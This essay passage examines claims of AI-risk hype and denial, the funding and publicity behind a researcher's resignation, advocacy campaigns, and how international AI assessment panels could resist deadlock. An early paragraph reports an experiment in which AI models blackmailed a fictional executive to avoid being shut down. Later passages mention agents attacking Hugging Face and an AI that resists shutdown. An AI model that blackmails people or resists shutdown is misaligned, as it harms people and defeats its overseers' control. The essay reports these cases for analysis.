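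Companies can also sell the product they warn about. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), a Chinese commentary published by Huxiu, gives the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced that advanced AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and, on the same page, gave the price at which 12 organisations could use its model. The warning helped to advertise the model. But a company that believed its model was dangerous would also restrict access, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether safety or marketing mattered more.

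Huxiu gives a better example of exaggeration. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the models down. Some models used blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately removed almost every acceptable alternative, and no model used blackmail when it faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic reported these conditions and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use, but headlines and short videos often left the conditions out. The result was genuine, but people who heard only the percentage would have overestimated how often models behave this way.

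### Who was behind Coxon's warning?

Sacks and others argued that Coxon's resignation was a publicity operation. The newsletter amuse on X sets out their evidence. *The Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's post, so someone must have briefed the paper in advance. Within 15 minutes of the post, staff at three groups that campaign on AI risk had shared it. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supports at least two of these groups, Encode AI and the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led an early investment round in Anthropic.

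Later in September, the news site Pirate Wires obtained an email in which a public relations firm with clients in AI safety tried to book an interview for Coxon the day after his post. When Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties, he had replied, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that he told *The Washington Post* that no organisation had helped promote the announcement before he posted it, but that he had asked about ten people in a group chat to share it. According to Huxiu, CNN reported that friends had also helped him with the wording.

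Coxon did have help, and his answer to Fox News was at best incomplete. But someone can brief a newspaper and ask friends to share a post without instructions from a donor. Supporters of Sacks's argument concede that the evidence is not conclusive. The account amuse on X accepts that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) says the connections do not necessarily disprove what Coxon said. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Pirate Wires did not show that his warnings were fabricated.

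Sacks made a stronger point about the content. Coxon had released no documents or data and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was predicting where competition would lead, and journalists who called him a whistleblower made his prediction look like a disclosure.

### A small network of donors

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the wider accusation that effective altruists used the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an open letter from AI company employees and Coxon's resignation to win support for slowing AI development. Two nonprofits openly helped organise the letter, which 1,300 employees signed. The rest of the argument relies mostly on personal and financial ties, including past jobs, old accounts on an effective altruism forum and former romantic relationships.

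AI safety is a small field that developed partly within effective altruism, so most of its specialists would have ties to that movement even without any coordination. The ties still matter, because if a few donors fund the researchers, the campaigners and the groups that investigate incidents, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people funded separately. But donors did not create the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI itself disclosed.

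Safety groups have also bought advertising on a large scale. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, announced a campaign called Protect What's Human with an initial budget of up to $8 million. Huxiu reports that the first round of spending was in five American states. Some advertisements showed farmers, carpenters and young parents and hardly mentioned AI. A public relations firm paid teachers, construction workers and veterans to make posts within a common framework.

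Both sides use similar techniques, such as having ordinary people deliver prepared messages. The Future of Life Institute announced its campaign and budget, whereas most of the posts that Dowdell traced did not mention a sponsor. But safety campaigners may use hidden sponsorship too. In September, the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying agency had offered her money to tell her viewers that AI would destroy humanity. She said the agency had supplied the script and would not name its client. She refused, and nobody has identified the client.

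The letter *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares anti-AI campaigns with the oil industry's past efforts to stoke fear of nuclear power. Businesses can profit from alarm as well as from doubt, but the comparison, like an accusation of denial, first requires evidence about the risk itself. If the danger is real, a campaign that draws attention to it may be one-sided without being false.

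### Replies to the charge of hype

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the argument that AI companies spread alarm as marketing. He says the companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, mainly through social pressure, and that worried employees often resign so that they can speak. A company that wanted to spread alarm would encourage its employees to talk about the risk. This is evidence against a coordinated marketing plan, but a company might still want its chief executive to give carefully worded warnings while keeping everyone else quiet.

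Coxon's finances do not fit the marketing theory well. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, but he had accused that company too.

The theory also has to explain why people with nothing to sell are concerned. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, even the AI researchers who had thought little about the subject gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or a similar disaster. Company publicity may have influenced some of them, but it is unlikely to be the only reason for their answers.

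According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Days later, Amodei called for companies and governments to jointly slow the development of the most advanced AI, and for regulation of any developer that would not join voluntarily. Critics find it suspicious that he kept building the technology. His supporters can answer that a company that stops alone only gives up the lead. Both interpretations fit what he did, so his proposal alone cannot show whether he is sincere.

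### How far does the comparison with tobacco and oil hold?

The cigarette companies defended their product together, but AI companies are publicly divided. Some have warned publicly that their product might kill everyone, which no cigarette company did in the 1950s. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have called for pacing the development of advanced AI, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose a broad slowdown. OpenAI is also divided internally, since its president helped to finance the super PAC that fights the kind of regulation Altman has said is needed.

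The messages also differ in subject. The tobacco companies disputed a specific scientific finding, whereas the AI campaigns described here were mostly about China, jobs, political bias and the cost of rules. Their arguments resemble those that oil companies later made for delaying climate policy more than the companies' earlier denial of climate science.

Some of these tactics resemble the tobacco industry's. R.J. Reynolds hid its role in a group that posed as a popular movement, and hidden sponsorship of influencers is similar. Kayser-Bril also notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that there was too little evidence to blame their products for harming users through addictive design. That case concerned social media, but it suggests that technology companies will argue that the evidence is too weak when they face claims for past harm.

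The statement closest to denial came from President Trump, who wrote in September that fears of AI "taking over the World" are "a HOAX". He was predicting that AI will not take over, which nobody can yet test, and accusing people who warn about it of deceiving the public. The surveys of AI researchers contradict that accusation as a general claim. His post is not evidence of an organised and funded effort, although Johnston found that White House accounts had joined the backlash.

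### Which documents would settle it?

As with tobacco and oil, the best evidence would come from internal papers. On AI, it would look something like this.

| Charge | What would support it | The closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company denies a risk | Its own tests show a danger that it tells the public does not exist | Arguments that rules are costly or unnecessary |
| A front group spreads denial | Scripts telling influencers to dispute a documented harm or incident | Scripts about China, jobs and personal data |
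| A company exaggerates a risk | Executives privately dismiss a danger they warn about in public | Commercial motives and the timing of warnings |
| Donors direct the alarm | Instructions to make claims that the recipients do not believe | Grants, shared contacts and a public relations firm's email |

None of the investigations described here found a document of the kind in the middle column. This is weak evidence that none exist, because outsiders did not see most of the tobacco industry's papers until decades after its campaign began, and Leading the Future is less than two years old. On present evidence, there are organised campaigns to influence AI policy, but no one has shown organised denial of AI risk in the strict sense, or an organised plan by companies or donors to invent such risk.

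### Have the campaigns affected the international panels?

None of these investigations shows that a campaign changed a finding, delayed a report or turned a government against the UN AI Panel or the International AI Safety Report. Birhane and colleagues came closest by studying news coverage around the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. But they were looking for influence on regulation, and did not examine how experts wrote the report prepared for those meetings.

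The September backlash came too late to explain American opposition to the two panels, which was already clear by February 2026. Leading the Future existed by then, and Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering while he advised the White House, so industry may have influenced the American position. But Leading the Future has concentrated on elections and domestic law, and the United States publicly objected at the UN to UN authority over AI.

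To show such influence, researchers would need correspondence between lobbyists and American officials, or drafts in which a finding became weaker after a company commented on it. Company representatives review the International AI Safety Report before publication, so their comments would be a good place to start.

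## What helps a panel withstand deadlock and denial?

Governments and companies will care about a panel's findings whatever its rules, but good rules can limit how far one objector or sponsor can delay or discredit those findings. Most of the remedies below are proposals that nobody has tested on a working panel. The main exception is communication, which psychologists have studied in large experiments.

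### Decision rules

Suppose the 40 members of a panel estimate the chance that, within two years, an AI agent will be able to shut down a regional power grid without expert help. Twenty-six members say 50 to 80%, ten say 10 to 30%, and four say less than 2%. The panel's finding will depend on its decision rule.

| Rule | How the finding might read |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | "AI agents may become able to contribute to attacks on power grids." |
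| Majority vote | "AI agents will probably be able to shut down a regional grid within two years (26 votes to 14)." |
| Majority and minority views with stated confidence | "Twenty-six members put the chance at 50 to 80%, because agents are quickly getting better at finding software flaws. Ten put it at 10 to 30%, because agents cannot practise on old grid equipment. Four put it below 2%, because they expect operators to intervene in time. Our confidence is low, since operators publish few test results." |

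If a panel must agree unanimously, its most doubtful members can reject every draft until only a vague one is left. A minister who reads it learns almost nothing about how likely the harm is, though opponents cannot point to a split among the members. A majority vote always produces a result, but the result depends on who is on the panel, so governments would have more reason to fight over seats. It also groups members who think the danger is moderate with those who think it is negligible.

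Publishing each group's estimate and reasons gives a government the most information to act on, and no member can block it. Opponents can quote the four doubters, but readers can see how few they are and judge their argument. But collecting the estimates takes time, and the numbers may look more precise than they are. Employers or governments could also put pressure on members, so the panel might publish the estimates without names.

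In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Mike Hulme discusses similar proposals for the IPCC, including expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their individual judgements. He thinks elicitation would have helped in the dispute over sea-level rise in the 2007 report. He also suggests that formal methods such as voting, elicitation and minority reports may be the only way for the IPCC to stay authoritative as it assesses more policies. However, elicitation is better suited to estimating the probability of an attack on a grid than to deciding whether a country should accept that risk, which is not a matter of probability.

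There is little direct evidence about which rule works best. The International AI Safety Report offers one small example of open dissent. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that Ireland's representative published a brief objection to the interim version, calling its general tone "excessively negative". The report still came out, and readers could judge the objection.

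A better decision rule for the experts does not help if governments must then approve the text by consensus. A panel's founders can allow a vote when consensus fails or, as with the UN AI Panel, let the experts publish without government approval.

### Two tracks

Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body could be fast, technically thorough and acceptable to every government. Many countries care more about sharing in AI's benefits than about the risks of the most advanced systems, but a report that covers everything takes longer and gives governments more to dispute. Their paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and an Oxford research group held in July 2024, before UN members had agreed to create a panel.

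They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists work on a text together over several years. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions. The two bodies could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other, so a deadlock among governments would not harm the scientists' report.

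The narrow report would need a permanent host organisation, and each candidate had a weakness. The network of government AI safety institutes had technical expertise but few members. The OECD had long experience with annual reports, but its members are mostly rich countries and decide by consensus. The International Science Council, a non-governmental association of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but often depended on funding for individual projects.

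As proposed, a broad UN assessment and a narrow expert one now exist side by side, but the UN AI Panel reports every year and governments do not approve its text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a UN process led only by scientists could dilute the discussion of risk and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The worry about dilution looks exaggerated so far, since the panel's preliminary report plainly described the difficulty of controlling highly autonomous systems. The worry about legitimacy seems better founded, because governments have not had to say whether they accept the findings.

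They also advised the UN not to rely too heavily on the independent report. The two bodies share some leaders and sources, which makes coordination easier but gives governments less of a second opinion. Running two bodies also costs more, and they compete for the same experts. Having two has not solved the problem that the United States backs neither.

### A process run by scientists

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes to start building consensus with researchers instead of governments. NeurIPS, the leading annual conference on AI research, had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Bommasani, who wrote before the UN AI Panel existed, argues that the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence well but that no institution helps AI scientists reach agreement where they have none.

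He suggests three inexpensive trials. A standing group could work on disputed questions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track could invite papers that survey researchers' views or explain why studies conflict. Organisers could also hold debates, and survey researchers before and after the conference to see whether their views had changed. Language technology researchers already surveyed their own field about controversial issues in 2022.

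Bommasani would begin with technical questions that policy depends on, such as which safety tests measure what they are supposed to. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" tests, but experts have not agreed on which tests qualify. Agreement on the tests would help regulators even if experts still disagreed about the probability of a catastrophe.

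He expects some researchers to object that policy falls outside the conference's role. He replies that peer review already helps to form scientific agreement, and that his proposed questions concern expertise, not whether regulation is good. To those who say the field is too divided, he answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who disagree about a risk may still agree on how to measure it.

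Industry influence is a more serious difficulty. Companies help fund NeurIPS, and their employees attend in large numbers and are among its leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a conference cannot replace its sponsors as easily as it can reassign a paper when a reviewer has a conflict. Another problem is that most attendees are experts on building AI, so a consensus among them would be of little use on questions about jobs or international security. The trials are still worth running, because they would cost little and a failure would show where researchers disagree.

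### Protection from interests

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest protection against hidden influence. IPCC authors must declare theirs at the start, and Bommasani notes that misconduct in such a prominent role would damage their reputations. The UN AI Panel also requires disclosure, though the UN does not have to publish what members disclose. Publication would mainly help reviewers and journalists, since experiments suggest that most readers give little weight to a speaker's vested interest.

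A panel could bar members from drafting or deciding on sections in which they have a financial stake, but let them answer colleagues' questions. This would be stricter than requiring disclosure, which leaves the conflict of interest in place. The panel would still have these members' knowledge, though it would lose some of their labour. The rule works only if other members know enough to check the answers, which is difficult when a company owns the relevant evidence.

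Pouget and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries to obtain such evidence. Companies would send them test results, usage statistics and records of harm, and the intermediaries would combine or anonymise sensitive details before passing the data to scientists. Governments could make reporting compulsory and legally protect companies that report accurately. One workshop participant saw "meaningful interest" from industry in such arrangements, but companies can withdraw from voluntary ones.

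METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to testing this idea, but Anthropic decided what to redact. An intermediary would be more useful if someone else made that decision. Few companies would volunteer on those terms, so governments would probably have to require them to take part.

### Telling the public

A panel's findings also have to hold up in public. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested the effect of telling people how many scientists agree. They recruited 10,527 people online and randomly assigned each to read a message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, an extended version of that message, or something unrelated.

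The table gives the effects of the basic message as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
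| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

With an effect of 0.47, the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who had not. For support for government action, the effect was 0.02 and the figure is 51%, where 50% would mean no effect. The message therefore corrected what people thought about scientists but hardly changed what they wanted governments to do. The extended version, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

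The message did not provoke a backlash on the political right. People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates at least as much as others, partly because their initial estimates were less accurate. But the samples did not represent whole countries. About 68% of participants had a university degree, and the national samples ranged from nine people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. Showing people a single message is also a weak test of how years of repetition might affect them.

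An AI panel could use a consensus message only for claims on which experts clearly agree. Experts do not agree on the probability of losing control of AI in the way that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Većkalov and colleagues cite evidence that even a little perceived dissent can weaken a consensus message. Publishing minority views may therefore make a panel less persuasive, but hiding them would mislead the governments it advises.

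Warning people about misinformation before they see it has produced weaker results than an earlier American experiment suggested. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues studied 6,816 people. One group saw no misinformation, another saw 20 real misleading tweets about climate change, and six more each read a different warning before seeing the tweets. The warnings stressed scientific agreement, scientists' trustworthiness, the benefits and drawbacks of climate action, moral duty, accuracy or positive emotions.

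Without a warning, the tweets made people feel less positive about climate action (an effect of −0.33) and less sure that climate change is real (−0.19). They also reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for tree planting (−0.24). The warnings did almost nothing to prevent these effects, and any protection was smaller than 0.20. The accuracy warning did help people tell true statements from false ones, by about as much as the tweets had harmed that ability.

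In an unplanned analysis, Spampatti and colleagues found that five of the six warnings protected people's feelings about climate action against the first tweet. The protection may have worn off as more tweets followed. The 2017 experiment warned people about a single petition and told them what was wrong with it, whereas these warnings were general. If that explains the difference in results, a panel would do better to answer a specific claim it expects than to warn about misinformation in general. But it would have to predict the claim correctly, and answering it might spread it to people who would not otherwise have heard it.

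Warnings can target exaggeration as well as denial. *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) reports an experiment with 521 people in which a warning made participants much more likely to see extreme portrayals of climate change as manipulative (an effect of 0.68). But people who found such posts more manipulative also reported weaker intentions to act, so a panel that warns against alarmism should avoid discrediting justified alarm.

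### Is seeking consensus a mistake?

Some critics think that aiming for consensus gives a panel the weakness its opponents exploit. In *The Limits of Consensus*, climate researchers Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that once governments had accepted the basic science, they needed "a full exploration of uncertainty" more than further agreement. Experts agree most easily on the expected outcome, and policymakers then focus on it and neglect unlikely disasters.

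Their main example was the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. In the extract that Grist republished, they point out that the IPCC's 2001 summary gave a figure for the ice sheet's possible contribution after 2100, while the 2007 summary did not mention it. Scientists had meanwhile seen ice move in ways their models could not reproduce. The top of the projected range of sea-level rise for this century also fell, although scientists had become less certain about the ice.

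Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of sea-level rise. They compared this with ozone research, where most scientists had dismissed the reactions that turned out to cause the Antarctic hole. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a published reply, called several of their statements misleading, including the one about consensus. The IPCC had disclosed that its projected range left out faster ice flow, though such caveats are easy to lose in a summary. Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed more short reports by small groups, perhaps with competing teams, and full assessments no more than once a decade.

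Curry (2012), in *Climate change*, argues that seeking consensus can also distort the science. As more experts endorse a view, others may give more weight to their colleagues' opinions than to the evidence. Defending the consensus then becomes a political task, and its defenders may dismiss honest critics as deniers. When a panel claims to speak for science as a whole, any error it makes looks like a failure of science, as the IPCC found with its mistake about Himalayan glaciers.

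Panel members do risk copying their colleagues, and a panel can reduce that risk by collecting their estimates before they discuss them. Curry's main example was the IPCC's consensus on the cause of recent warming, which she called "manufactured", but later evidence strengthened that finding. This counts against her claim that the IPCC's procedure had made it overconfident about the finding, though it does not show that the procedure was sound.

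The political scientist Daniel Sarewitz makes a more fundamental objection in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004). He argues that more research can deepen a dispute, because each discipline finds different facts and each side can choose the ones that suit its values. He compares such disputes with the 2000 presidential election in Florida. George W. Bush's certified lead was 537 votes, while machines had failed to register a valid choice on more than 175,000 ballots. Experts could have spent years arguing over how to count them, since the winner depended on which ballots counted as valid. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most Americans accepted the outcome.

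Sarewitz concludes that politicians should settle the conflict of values first. He notes that the United States passed its main environmental laws when it knew much less about the environment than it does now. But in his example of the disputed 2000 election in Florida, both sides accepted the authority of a court, and governments have nothing comparable for AI. It is also hard to settle values before facts, because people may not know what they are willing to give up until they know how large a danger is.

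A shared scientific understanding of the risks helps governments negotiate, because without one they can argue over facts as well as costs. Pouget and colleagues go further and take the common view that governments need this understanding before they can act together, calling it a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation. That is too strong as a general rule, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. Governments can also accept a report that sets out which points are settled, which are disputed and how bad the worst plausible outcome would be, without having to agree on a single number.

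### Triggers fixed in advance

Curry recommends policies that work tolerably under many assumptions and that governments can change as they learn more. One way to build in such changes is to agree in advance on what to do if a specific event happens. Bommasani mentions such "if-then" protocols as a way for researchers to reach consensus. The parties have to decide what to measure, who measures it, what level triggers action and what that action is.

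A conditional rule can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. In the earlier example, one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%, and a rule would halve the probability at a cost of 1% of the loss. The second person rejects the rule today. Suppose she believes that a catastrophe would require an AI system that could copy itself and resist shutdown, and that there is only a 2% chance anyone will build one. If a test finds such a system, her estimate of the risk should rise to 6% (0.12% divided by 2%). The rule would then be worth up to 3% of the loss, three times its cost, so she can agree today to adopt it after a positive test. The first person would prefer to adopt the rule now, but he would rather have a conditional rule than none.

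This bargain depends on the warning coming in time. If only a quarter of possible catastrophes would produce a positive test first, her estimate after a positive test would be 1.5%, and the rule's burdens would outweigh its benefits. They would also outweigh its benefits if AI improved so quickly that the rule took effect too late.

Choosing what to measure is also difficult. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Regulators can measure computing power fairly reliably, but experts disagree about how well it indicates danger. Data on how people use a model may be a better guide, but they are harder to collect and available only after release. Bommasani suggests combining measures, such as computing power and test results. Even a well-chosen reporting trigger can be revoked, and President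 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

People may also mistake a trigger for the point at which danger begins. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has long worked on climate change, describes how many people came to see the 1.5°C warming target as a cliff edge, although it was never described that way in the science. When warming passed 1.5°C in 2024, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. Setting several triggers, each with stricter measures than the last, would reduce this problem, though each one gives negotiators something else to argue about.

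A trigger can make denial harder, because a company that has accepted a standard of proof cannot easily demand a higher one later. The company can still dispute whether the evidence meets the standard. Anthropic and its outside assessors, for example, have disagreed about one of the company's own thresholds. Negotiators should therefore settle in advance who decides in doubtful cases, and whether the action goes ahead if a developer withholds the data.
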